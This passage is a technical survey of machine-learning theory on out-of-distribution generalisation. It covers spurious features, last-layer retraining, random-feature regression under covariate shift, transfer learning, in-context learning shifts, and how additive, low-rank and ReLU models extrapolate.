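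Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for a spurious feature that takes the values ±1. Let q be the length of the stable weight vector needed for the minority alone, divided by the length needed for all the data. The weight of the spurious feature lies between 1 − 2√q and 1/q − 1, so it is at least 0.6 when q = 0.04 and at most 0.11 when q = 0.9.

The second cause is that training stops. Let both features be ±1, so that the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious one, and let the spurious feature agree with the label with probability p. Write a for the stable weight and b for the spurious weight. Gradient flow on the exponential loss gives

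db/dt = e^(−a) ( p e^(−b) − (1 − p) e^b ),

so b approaches ½ log(p/(1 − p)) and stays there. For p = 0.9 that is 1.10. The classifier comes to ignore the spurious feature only because a keeps growing, and a grows like log t. After a training time of a million, b is still 8% of a, and halving that share takes a time of roughly a million million.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copies don't change the maximum-margin classifier, yet the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. The theory predicts no failure on these easy tasks when both causes are absent, but it doesn't cover features that are harder to learn or only partly informative.

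### Blaming the head instead of the features

These results describe which features a classifier relies on, which can differ from the features it has learned. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) separated the two by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on several training environments, freezing its features, and training a new head on labelled data that included the test environment. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points above the best methods of the time. It was usually close to that of a network trained end to end on all the environments, although on a few the gap was about 5 points. The same procedure did not work well on features that had only been pretrained, so the number of features alone can't explain the result.

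This doesn't contradict the finding that fine-tuning distorts features, because a head trained on test data can repair much of the damage.

Labels from the test environment aren't available in practice, so Rosenfeld and colleagues propose domain-adjusted regression (DARE), which trains a head without them. They assume that each environment distorts the same underlying features u in its own way:

x = A_e u, y = β⋆·u + noise.

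The weights β⋆ are the same in every environment, while A_e and the mean of u can vary. In each training environment, DARE rescales and rotates the frozen features so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity, which undoes A_e under a further assumption about its structure. It then fits one head to all the environments, constrained so that no environment's mean affects the prediction. At test time it applies the average of the training adjustments. DARE therefore keeps useful features that IRM would discard because their scale varies between environments.

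With unlimited data, the fitted head is β⋆ without its component in the directions where the training means vary. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this head is minimax against an adversary who chooses the test environment within certain limits. If the mean of u has length at most ρ and the adjustment errors don't mix the two sets of directions, the worst-case excess error is

(1 + ρ²)‖β⋆‖².

A predictor that always outputs zero has the same worst-case error. The minimax result therefore shows only that no method can guarantee a lower error against this adversary, and that error may still be large. The printed theorem also covers adjustment errors that mix the directions, but the value it gives for them exceeds the zero predictor's worst-case error, which is impossible for a minimax method. DARE is more useful for milder shifts. If the average adjustment happens to be right, DARE's only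 error comes from the component it removed.

A second theorem shows that if the means vary in R directions, R environments are enough to find and remove all of those directions. With fewer environments, the bound on the extra error shrinks like √(r/E), where E is the number of environments and r, the effective rank, is the total variance of the means divided by the largest variance in any direction. For variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, r stays below 1.65 however many directions there are. Earlier results gave only a threshold for the number of environments, with no rate below it. But the new bound also divides by the smallest gap between consecutive variances, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for 100 such directions, so it shows how the error scales with E but is too large to be a useful estimate of the error itself.

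The table gives average accuracy in per cent on unseen environments for three ways of training a head on the same frozen features.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 42.0 | 42.4 |

DARE gains at most about 3 points, far less than training the head on test labels does. So the features may be adequate, but the training environments don't contain enough information to find the right head.

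### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A small amount of the right data can supply that information. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. An ordinary network was 73.8% accurate on its worst group, such as waterbirds on land, but 93.7% accurate on the worse class when the background was plain grey. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched background reached 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the normal images. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

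Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, discards the head and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Background and label are unrelated in that set, so the background no longer helps predict the label. They took the balanced examples from held-out data, which worked better than reusing the training data. They fitted ten heads to different balanced subsets, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and averaged the heads.

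The results below are percentages for ResNet-50 and the language model BERT, which were standard at the time. Group DRO, the strongest competitor, trains the whole network, giving more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. It needs group labels for all the training data.

| Data set | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new head | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, new head |
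|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The new head loses some average accuracy because the spurious feature is informative on data like the training set. The method also requires knowing the spurious feature and labelling it in the balanced examples. Kirichenko and colleagues mention later work by Qiu and colleagues that avoids this requirement by retraining the head on withheld training examples, giving more weight to those with high loss.

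Kirichenko and colleagues tested when a network fails to learn the stable feature at all, using images that show a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. A new head could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of training images, but not when the match was perfect. When two similar-looking digits or two kinds of clothing replaced the vehicles, a new head did well even after a perfect match, so the outcome depends on how much harder the stable feature is to learn.

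ImageNet networks show a similar limit. When the shape and texture of an object conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies it by shape 21% of the time. Retraining only its head on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81%.

The probing results from 2026 are also mixed. Labels from every domain were enough for Ying and colleagues' truth probe, but new heads only partly restored accuracy in Ruiz and colleagues' robot model.

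## Exact error formulas in high dimensions

Besides bounding σ_min, random-matrix theory can give the OOD error itself in the limit where the number of examples n, the input dimension d and the number of features N grow in fixed ratios. The limiting error depends on the variances of the training inputs in all principal directions, not just the smallest variance.

### Random features and the measure of shift

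Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derive this limit for a network whose feature map is random and untrained. The features are g(x) = h(Wx/√d), where W has independent standard normal entries and h is an activation function such as ReLU. Ridge regression with penalty γ fits the head. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are y = w⋆·x/√d + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². The entries of w⋆ are also standard normal, so the true weights favour no direction.

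For each principal direction of the training inputs, let λ be the variance of the training inputs along that direction and r the variance of the test inputs along it. As d grows, the collection of pairs (λ, r) approaches a fixed distribution, and the limiting error depends on the shift only through that distribution.

The derivation has three steps. First, in high dimensions, each nonlinear feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise, so a Gaussian model with matching variances can replace the feature matrix. For the same reason, the network can learn only the linear part of a label rule. Second, the expected error becomes a sum of traces of products and inverses of Gaussian matrices. Third, free probability, a calculus for large random matrices, gives the limits of these traces through coupled equations that reduce to one equation with one unknown.

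That equation is simplest when N is much larger than n and the training and test inputs have the same total variance. Write E for the average over the pairs (λ, r). The unknown a solves

a = (n/d) / (γ_eff + E[λ/(1 + aλ)]).

For linear features, γ_eff equals γ. A nonlinear activation rescales γ and adds a constant ω, because the noise-like part of the features acts as an additional penalty. In a direction with training variance λ, the fitted weight averages aλ/(1 + aλ) times the true weight.

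The best penalty makes γ_eff equal to σ², whatever the test distribution. This agrees with the earlier result that ridge regression has the lowest average error of any linear method when the true weights favour no direction. The excess OOD error is then

E[r/(1 + aλ)].

### Two groups of directions with swapped variances

Suppose half the directions have training variance 3 and the other half have 1/3, and the two variances swap at test time. Let n = d and σ² = γ_eff = ½. Substituting a = 1 gives E[λ/(1 + λ)] = ½(¾ + ¼) = ½. The right-hand side of the equation is then 1/(½ + ½) = 1, so a = 1 is the solution.

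| Directions | Training variance | Test variance | Average share of the true weight learned | Contribution to ID error | Contribution to OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 3 | 1/3 | 75% | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Second half | 1/3 | 3 | 25% | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Total | | | | 0.50 | 1.17 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.67 on either distribution. Unpenalised least squares on the raw inputs would have an infinite expected error here, because n = d.

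The formula also separates bias, the error of the average prediction, from variance, the error caused by randomness in the training data. The shift raises the bias from 0.19 to 0.85 and leaves the variance at 0.31. So all the extra error comes from the penalty, which shrinks the weights most in the directions where the test inputs vary most. Doubling n nearly halves the ID error, to 0.26, but lowers the OOD error by only 30%, to 0.82.

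### Harder and easier shifts

Tripuraneni and colleagues call one shift harder than another if it puts relatively more test variance on directions with little training variance, without lowering total test variance. More precisely, the ratio of the first shift's r to the second's must not increase as λ grows. The swap above is harder than no shift, since this ratio is 9 in the weak directions and 1/9 in the strong ones.

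When total variances are equal, a harder shift never has a lower bias than an easier one, and if σ² ≤ ω, it never has a lower error either. For ReLU features, ω is 0.36 times the average training variance.

If the noise exceeds that level, the order can reverse. A model with too small a penalty may fit label noise mainly through the directions where training inputs vary most, and an easy shift increases the test variance in those directions. With infinitely many features, the best penalty restores the order for any amount of noise.

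Many pairs of shifts have no fixed order of difficulty. In one example, the test variances are permutations of the same four numbers. Which of two such shifts causes the larger error depends on the number of features and the activation function, so no measure of the shift alone could rank them.

### What more features can fix

As the penalty tends to zero, and if N > n and the total variances are equal, the limiting error has the form

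c + (n/(N − n)) · A · (ω + E[r/(1 + aλ)]).

Neither a nor the positive constant A depends on N or on the test distribution. The constant c depends on the test distribution but not on N. For the ID error, r equals λ.

The error is infinite at N = n, where the model has just enough features to fit every label. The factor n/(N − n) falls to 1 at N = 2n and to 0.01 at N = 101n. Extra features therefore lower both errors, and they lower the OOD error more if the shift is hard. This may explain why large models often lose less accuracy under a shift than small ones. But adding features does not remove c. In the swapped example, the OOD error is still 1.17 with infinitely many features and the best penalty.

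When a network has fewer features than examples, the best penalty for a hard shift can be much larger than the best penalty for the training distribution. If a developer tunes the penalty on ID data, adding features may therefore raise the OOD error at some network sizes.

### Why ID and OOD errors fall on a line

Recht and colleagues found that when one classifier was 1 percentage point more accurate than another on CIFAR-10, it tended to be 1.7 points more accurate on CIFAR-10.1. Researchers have since found similar straight lines for many other data sets. The formula produces such a line for squared error. Both errors are linear in n/(N − n), so as N varies the OOD error is a linear function of the ID error, with slope

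(ω + E[r/(1 + aλ)]) / (ω + E[λ/(1 + aλ)]).

The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. It is about 1.6 for ReLU features and the swapped variances with n = d. Tripuraneni and colleagues find the same pattern in ImageNet classifiers, with a slope above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for images on which human annotators mostly agreed.

The theorem covers models that differ only in their number of features, whereas the published lines also include models with different architectures. When N < n, the relation is strongly curved. A small penalty bends the line only slightly.

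### What disagreement between models reveals

Baek and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in sources of randomness, such as the initial weights, and recorded how often the two agreed. When OOD accuracy was a linear function of ID accuracy, OOD agreement was also a linear function of ID agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer could then estimate the line from unlabelled data and use it to predict OOD accuracy.

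Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, tested this idea in the random-feature model, measuring disagreement by the mean squared difference between two models' predictions. Suppose the two models share a training set but have different random features. With no penalty and N > n, their disagreement is

2 (n/(N − n)) · A · (ω + E[r/(1 + aλ)]),

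which is exactly twice the part of the error that depends on N. So the error equals c plus half the disagreement. This explains why the two lines have the same slope. It doesn't explain why they had the same intercept in Baek and colleagues' experiments, because the disagreement line passes through zero and the error line generally doesn't.

Two models with infinitely many features and the same training set would agree on every input in the swapped example, despite their OOD error of 1.17. Their shared mistakes come from the training data, so comparing them can't reveal those mistakes. (The bound of Rosenfeld and Garg deals with this problem by training a second classifier specifically to disagree with the first.)

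The result also depends on what the two models share. If they have different training sets as well as different features, the disagreement line has the same slope but a different intercept. If they share the features and differ only in their training sets, disagreement does not follow a line.

Lee and colleagues then fitted random ReLU features to 1,000 real images at a time, with N between 3,000 and 49,000. The test sets were corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of a small ImageNet, and tissue slides from a hospital not used in training. Disagreement between models with a shared training set followed the predicted line on all three test sets, although the images aren't Gaussian. The errors showed no clear line on the ImageNet images or the tissue slides. The researchers attribute this to a change in the label rule, which affects errors but can't affect disagreement. So finding a line for disagreement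 is not good evidence that the errors follow one too.

### Pooling data from two sources

Developers often have a few labelled examples from the test distribution, which they could add to a larger source data set. In *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate when this helps a linear model with more weights than examples. Many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly in such a model. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest one, called the minimum-norm interpolator.

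Let there be n₁ source and n₂ target examples, with n = n₁ + n₂ < d. Suppose all inputs have variance 1 in every direction, and let D be the squared distance between the true source weights and the true target weights w⋆. With labels y = w⋆·x + ε, the limiting excess errors on the target distribution are

- target data only: (1 − n₂/d)‖w⋆‖² + σ²n₂/(d − n₂),
- pooled data: (1 − n/d)‖w⋆‖² + σ²n/(d − n) + D·n₁(d − n₁)/(d(d − n)).

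The first term in each is the error from the part of w⋆ outside the span of the training inputs. The second is the error from fitting the noise exactly, and it grows without limit as the number of examples approaches d. Pooling reduces the first term and increases the second.

In an example with d = 600, n₁ = 300, n₂ = 100, σ² = 1 and ‖w⋆‖² = 5, the error is 4.37 with target data only and 3.67 + 0.75D with pooled data, so pooling helps when D is below 0.93, or 19% of ‖w⋆‖². If ‖w⋆‖² is instead below 3.6, pooling hurts even when D = 0 and the source and target examples come from the same distribution. This happens because the models interpolate. Extra data from the same distribution wouldn't hurt ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty. When the signal is very weak, always predicting zero beats both interpolators.

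Song and colleagues also analyse covariate shift, with the same true weights in both data sets. The target inputs have variance 1 in every direction, while the source inputs have variance κ > 1 in half the directions and 1/κ in the rest. A larger κ lowers the pooled error when n₁ < d/2 and raises it when n₁ > d/2. This happens because a direction with large inputs can fit label noise with only a small change in its weight. The high-variance directions can fit nearly all of the source noise when there are fewer than d/2 source examples, but with more examples the low-variance directions must fit some of it too, which requires large weights.

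The proposition as printed is missing a condition on the true weights w⋆. The result is correct when w⋆ favours no direction. But if w⋆ lies entirely in the low-variance directions and there is no noise, a larger κ raises the error even when n₁ < d/2.

### Fine-tuning and inputs that are not Gaussian

Instead of pooling the data, a developer can start from pretrained weights and fine-tune them on n target examples. In a linear model with d > n, stochastic gradient descent converges to the weight vector closest to the starting point that fits every label. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2025), in *Universality in Transfer Learning for Linear Models*, assume that the errors in the pretrained weights are random and affect all directions of the target inputs equally. Let e be the excess error of the pretrained weights on the target distribution. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the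 error after fine-tuning is

(1 − n/d)e + σ²n/(d − n),

and it is higher for any other covariance. Fine-tuning therefore helps only if n/d < 1 − σ²/e. With e = 4 and σ² = 1, the error falls to 3 at n = d/2, returns to 4 at n = 0.75d and reaches 9.4 at n = 0.9d. When σ² ≥ e, fine-tuning to a perfect fit never helps. (The published argument for this last claim contains a false inequality, but the claim follows directly from the formula.)

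Real inputs aren't Gaussian, so these formulas would be of limited use without universality theorems, which show that other distributions with the same means and covariances give the same limit. The proofs replace the data with Gaussian data in small steps and show that the total change is negligible. Song and colleagues assume that the inputs are linear mixtures of independent variables. Ghane and colleagues allow much more general dependence between an input's coordinates. They assume that the first six moments are bounded in every direction and that quadratic functions of an input stay close to their averages.

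Exact formulas also assume that the smallest singular value of the data matrix stays away from zero, so lower bounds on that value are still needed. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026), for example, derives the error of unpenalised regression by letting the penalty γ tend to zero in the ridge formula. The argument requires every non-zero eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix to be at least some c > 0, because it bounds the resulting change in a key term of the bias by a fixed constant times γ²/c².

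The theorem for classification uses a separate Gaussian for each class, because matching only the overall mean and covariance isn't always enough. For example, if two classes have means μ and −μ, a single Gaussian with the same overall mean and covariance contains no information about the classes.

Other exact results cover more complicated training. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression* (2025) gives the limiting error after training on several data sets in turn, each with its own covariance. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives the OOD error throughout training.

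### Features after one gradient step

A random feature map is not trained on data, so its theory can describe the effects of width, noise and coverage, but not whether training finds features that also work on other distributions or damages good ones. Theorists have begun to study these effects of training by analysing a single gradient step on the feature map.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, train a two-layer network this way to tell classes apart, then examine its features on classes it has never seen. After the step, the features are approximately the initial random ones plus a component that depends on the input only through its inner product with a few "spike directions". With two training classes there is one such direction,

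b = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where the labels are ±1. For classes of equal size, b is half the difference between the class means.

Training doesn't help distinguish inputs perpendicular to b, since only the random features separate them. For a new class with mean μ, the effect of training depends on b·μ. Training moves two new classes apart if their values of b·μ are large and have opposite signs, and closer together if the signs are the same. For example, a network trained to distinguish cars from birds might separate a new car from a new bird but make two new bird species look more alike.

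Experiments on standard image collections mostly agreed with this. New classes formed better clusters when the training classes came from the same domain, such as birds. Adding training classes helped only when they were related.

The theory doesn't give an error rate, however. It measures the "cohesion" of a class by the average inner product between the features of two of its members, which also grows if the feature vectors become longer. Yoo and colleagues derive exact expressions for cohesion and separability, but evaluate them numerically to establish how they vary with b·μ.

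*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives error formulas after one training step. The step adds one direction aligned with the target, and its effect grows with the learning rate and the depth of the network. If the head is then fitted with a ridge penalty, this feature learning enlarges the fitted weights, which offsets the penalty's shrinkage but amplifies noise. Without a penalty, the feature learning makes no difference. The formulas assume that training and test data have the same distribution. In the swapped example, the penalty is already optimal for every test distribution, so enlarging all the weights by a common factor would raise the OOD error.

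### Shifts in in-context learning

For in-context learning, there are exact formulas that do include a shift. They describe linear attention, a simplified transformer layer. When the prompt contains m examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of a regression task, the prediction for a new input x is essentially

x·A( (1/m) Σ yᵢxᵢ ),

where pretraining has fixed the matrix A.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) calculates the error when the covariance of the inputs changes to Σ_ood, and one of its terms is proportional to tr(AΣ_ood³A). A simple case shows where the cube comes from. If the pretraining inputs have variance 1 in every direction and prompts are long, the best A is the identity. If the test inputs then have variance s, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches s times the true weights, so every prediction is too large by a factor of s. The error per input dimension is s(1 − s)², which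 includes an s³ term when expanded. At s = 2 this equals the error from always predicting zero, and at s = 3 it is four times as large. Least squares on the same prompt avoids this error because it estimates the covariance from the prompt instead of relying on the pretraining covariance.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, keep the inputs the same and change the tasks. The true weight vectors have covariance C_train in pretraining and C_test afterwards. In the limit, the error is a term that ignores the directions of the test tasks plus

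tr(C_test K)/d,

where K has the same principal directions as C_train. K is largest where the pretraining tasks varied least, which Letey and colleagues prove for more than d² pretraining prompts. Test tasks in those directions therefore have the highest errors, much as test inputs did in the ridge formula.

Increasing the number of distinct pretraining tasks can raise the error if the test tasks lie in directions where pretraining tasks vary little. Pretraining on the test distribution is also not always best. When there are few distinct tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions can lower the error, because the model then learns those directions well instead of all of them poorly.

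The researchers also trained a small nonlinear transformer on the same kind of problem, with 20-dimensional inputs. Across test distributions, the transformer's errors had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measure tr(C_test K) and 0.96 with the much simpler tr(C_test C_train⁻¹), which needs no random-matrix theory.

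## What can be proved for nonlinear functions and networks

The exact formulas for random features apply to nonlinear networks, but in that limit the networks learn only the linear part of the label rule. For other nonlinear models, theorists have to ask again whether good predictions in training say anything about predictions elsewhere. Dong and Ma (2023), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, capture this in one number for a class of functions:

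τ = the largest value of E_ood[(f − g)²] / E_id[(f − g)²] over all pairs f, g in the class.

If the class contains the true label rule, we can take g to be that rule, so the OOD error of any f in the class is at most τ times its ID error. For linear functions, τ is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the mean square of the test inputs to that of the training inputs. If the class contains all bounded functions, τ is the largest density ratio, which is infinite if test inputs can fall outside the training support.

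Dong and Ma prove that if the test distribution reaches outside the training support, then under a mild condition there are two-layer networks that agree perfectly on the training distribution but differ greatly on the test distribution. A single neuron can cause this with one-dimensional inputs. If all training inputs are below 1, a neuron that outputs max(0, x − 1) is zero on all of them, so adding any multiple of it to a network changes only the predictions for inputs above 1. A positive result therefore needs a smaller class of functions.

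### Sums of functions of single inputs

Suppose we want to predict lightning storms from temperature x₁ and rainfall x₂. The west and east coasts of the United States have similar ranges of temperature and of rainfall but different combinations of them, because rain comes in the cold season on the west coast but mostly doesn't on the east coast. Dong and Ma study this kind of shift for functions of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where f₁ and f₂ can be any functions.

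Let each variable have two values. The training months are cold and wet, cold and dry, or warm and dry, and the test months are warm and wet. The density ratio is infinite, but

f(warm, wet) = f(warm, dry) + f(cold, wet) − f(cold, dry),

and the training data determine all three terms on the right. Without the cold, dry months this would fail. We could add 10 to f₁(warm) and subtract 10 from f₂(dry), and no training prediction would change, but the prediction for warm, wet months would rise by 10. In general, draw a graph with a node for each value of each variable and an edge for each combination in the training data. The graph has to be connected.

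For data with errors, it also matters how well connected the graph is. Let B be the largest ratio of test to training frequency for any single value of x₁ or x₂. Let ρ be the highest correlation, in training, between any function of x₁ and any function of x₂. Dong and Ma's theorem then says

τ ≤ 2B/(1 − ρ).

The quantity 1 − ρ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the graph. The proof of the bound starts by moving a constant between f₁ and f₂ so that both have the same training mean. Since their correlation is at least −ρ, they can't cancel completely, and E_id[f²] is at least (1 − ρ)(E_id[f₁²] + E_id[f₂²]). On the test side, E_ood[f²] is at most 2(E_ood[f₁²] + E_ood[f₂²]), which is at most 2B(E_id[f₁²] + E_id[f₂²]). If the three kinds of training month are equally common, then B = 3 and ρ = 0.5, so the bound, 2B/(1 − ρ), is 12, while the exact value of τ is 9.

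The result extends to continuous inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ in training, and each keeps the same distribution at test time, the bound is 2/(1 − |ρ|), or 20 for ρ = 0.9. The linear function x₁ − x₂ reaches 20 when the test distribution has x₂ = −x₁. The bound is no larger for nonlinear f₁ and f₂ than for linear ones because, when x₁ and x₂ are jointly Gaussian, f₁(x₁) and f₂(x₂) are never more strongly correlated than x₁ and x₂ themselves. Dong and Ma also cover sums over d coordinates, provided that every pair of coordinates is jointly Gaussian and the covariance matrix has no zero eigenvalue.

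The weak point is the additive form. If some additive function has a mean squared error of ε averaged over the two distributions, Dong and Ma bound the OOD error of any additive f by

(8τ + 4)ε + 4τ × (its ID error).

With τ = 9 the first term is 76ε. Warm, wet months might produce far more lightning than the separate effects of warmth and rain added together, and this wouldn't show in the training data above, because an additive function fits any three values exactly. Estimating ε requires labels from the test distribution, as does estimating λ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

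When there are many variables, an additive function can be determined from a small fraction of the possible combinations of values. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) represents each combination as a vector of zeros and ones marking which values occur. If the vector for a new combination is a weighted sum of vectors from the training data, with weights that add up to 1, then its label is the same weighted sum of their labels. In the weather example, the weights are 1, 1 and −1. For ten variables with ten values each, 91 well-chosen combinations determine an additive function on all ten billion, provided the labels have no noise.

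*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) allows some interactions by adding terms in which a nonlinear function acts on a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Because the noise enters before the function, labels at the edge of the training range reflect the function's values slightly beyond it. This idea comes from Shen and Meinshausen's engression. The interaction terms have to satisfy monotonicity conditions, but the additive part doesn't.

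### Products of two feature maps

A product structure also permits new combinations. In *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023) consider inputs with two parts, s and t, such as an object and its lighting. They assume that the expected label is an inner product f(s)·g(t), where the feature maps f and g have k outputs each. CLIP compares images with captions through such an inner product. The multi-task model of pretraining has the same form, with a task in place of t and its head in place of g(t).

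Arrange the expected labels in a matrix M with a row for each s and a column for each t. Its rank is at most k. Split the rows and the columns into two groups each, so that M has four blocks, and suppose the training data cover every block except M₂₂. Write F₁ and F₂ for the matrices whose rows are the features f(s) in the two groups of rows, and G₁ and G₂ for the same with g(t). Then M₁₁ = F₁G₁ᵀ, M₁₂ = F₁G₂ᵀ and M₂₁ = F₂G₁ᵀ. If F₁ and G₁ both have rank k, multiplying out gives

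M₂₁ M₁₁⁺ M₁₂ = F₂G₂ᵀ = M₂₂,

where M₁₁⁺ is the pseudoinverse. The three known blocks determine the fourth.

The smallest case has k = 1 and one number in each block. If the known entries are 2, 3 and 4, the fourth is 3 × 4/2 = 6. An additive rule would give 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, and the three training entries don't show which rule is right.

Suppose the learner gets the first entry wrong by 0.1, using 2.1 instead of 2. The fourth entry then comes out as 5.7 instead of 6. The entries 0.2, 3 and 0.4 also imply a fourth entry of 6, but changing 0.2 to 0.3 gives 4. The first block here is a single positive number, which is its own singular value, so the smallest singular value is 2 in the first matrix and 0.2 in the second. For any invertible first block, a small error E changes the implied fourth block by about −M₂₁M₁₁⁻¹EM₁₁⁻¹M₁₂. This expression contains the inverse twice, so the change can grow like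 1/σ_min(M₁₁)². Under the additive rule, an error of 0.1 in the first entry always shifts the answer by 0.1.

If the first block lacks a feature, the fourth block is undetermined. For example, if the first row of a 2×2 table is 0, 0 and the second row starts with 3, the last entry can be any number and the table still has rank 1. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore require that in every direction of feature space, the mean square of f(s) in the second group is at most a constant times its mean square in the first. They require the same of g(t). This coverage condition applies to the features, not to the combinations of inputs.

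Real matrices rarely have an exact low rank. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) used matrix completion to get a guarantee for unseen combinations, but earlier results for such systematically missing blocks assumed either an exact low rank or a sharp drop in the singular values. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the singular values to decline gradually. Their main tool bounds how much a matrix's best rank-k approximation changes when an error E is added to the matrix. Let r = (σ_k − σ_{k+1})/σ_k be the relative gap between the matrix's kth and (k+1)th singular values. If the largest singular value of E satisfies σ_max(E) ≤ ½σ_k r, the size of the change is at most 18/r times the size of E, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

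The sine-theta theorem divides by the absolute gap σ_k − σ_{k+1} instead. If the singular values halve at each step, the absolute gap at k = 10 is about 0.0005, and dividing by it multiplies the error by about 2,000. The relative gap is ½ at every k, so the new factor is 36. However, the condition on E is strict in this example, requiring σ_max(E) to be below 0.00025.

They use this tool to prove that, for a procedure that fits the feature maps in two stages, the OOD error tends to zero as the sample grows. The proof requires only that the i-th eigenvalue of the features' covariance fall at least as fast as 1/i^(1+γ) for some γ > 0. Fitting both maps in one stage has a weaker guarantee, which requires γ > 3 and features that turn out to be well-conditioned. Both results concern the best fit to the data, so they don't show that gradient descent on a deep network would find it.

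### ReLU networks far from the training data

Standard networks impose neither of these structures. Their behaviour beyond their training data depends on the architecture and on training. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that networks with ReLU activations quickly become linear along any straight line out from the origin.

Each neuron in a two-layer network outputs max(0, w·x + b). At distance h from the origin in the direction u, w·x + b equals h(w·u) + b, which changes sign at most once as h grows. Beyond the last sign change in the network, every neuron outputs either zero or a linear function of h, so their sum is also linear in h. The published theorem concerns very wide trained networks, which behave like regression with the neural tangent kernel.

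A ReLU network can't approximate most nonlinear functions far outside its training range. Suppose it has learned x² perfectly between −1 and 1 and continues past x = 1 in a straight line with the slope it has there, which is 2. At x = 3 it predicts 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that if the true function is linear and the training inputs lie in every direction from the origin, the network learns the function everywhere. Linear regression needs much less coverage. In d dimensions, d linearly independent inputs determine a linear model's weights, but a ReLU network can have a different slope in each direction.

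Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that for some training sets, infinitely wide fully connected networks with ReLU-like activations make predictions that grow without limit when averaged over random starting weights. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network prevents this for every training set. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and variance, so making a distant input ten times larger hardly changes what the later layers receive.

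In kernel terms, the normalisation keeps Θ(x, x), the kernel value of an input with itself, below some constant C for every input. For n training labels of size at most Y, a standard kernel argument then bounds every average prediction by

Y √(Cn/λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training inputs. The bound printed in the paper grows only with the square root of Y, which can't hold in general, because doubling all the labels doubles the average prediction. The conclusion that predictions stay bounded is unaffected.

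Bounded predictions can still be inaccurate. In experiments on sine, linear and quadratic functions, Ziomek and colleagues found that ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation levelled off, which is wrong for the linear function. They also show that the architecture alone does not guarantee bounded predictions, since some weights fit the training data perfectly and still give unbounded ones. The bound depends on which of the weights that fit the data gradient descent finds.

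Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, describe that choice for networks of ordinary width. They start from a formula by Domingos. Let K_t(x, x′) be the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at x and at x′, taken with respect to the weights at time t. Under gradient flow,

f_T(x) = f_0(x) − (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) ℓ′ᵢ(t) dt,

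where ℓ′ᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss on example i. Training can thus change a prediction only through inputs whose gradients overlap with those of the training examples.

Guo and colleagues extend the formula to the usual stochastic training methods, with an approximation error proportional to the learning rate. They also show that the error left after training lies mostly in directions on which the kernel has little effect. In small experiments, extrapolation failed when the test inputs' gradients pointed in directions missing from the training gradients. Their smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks. The formula also doesn't predict OOD error in advance, because the kernel depends on the training run.

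### How the choice of input features decides the extrapolation

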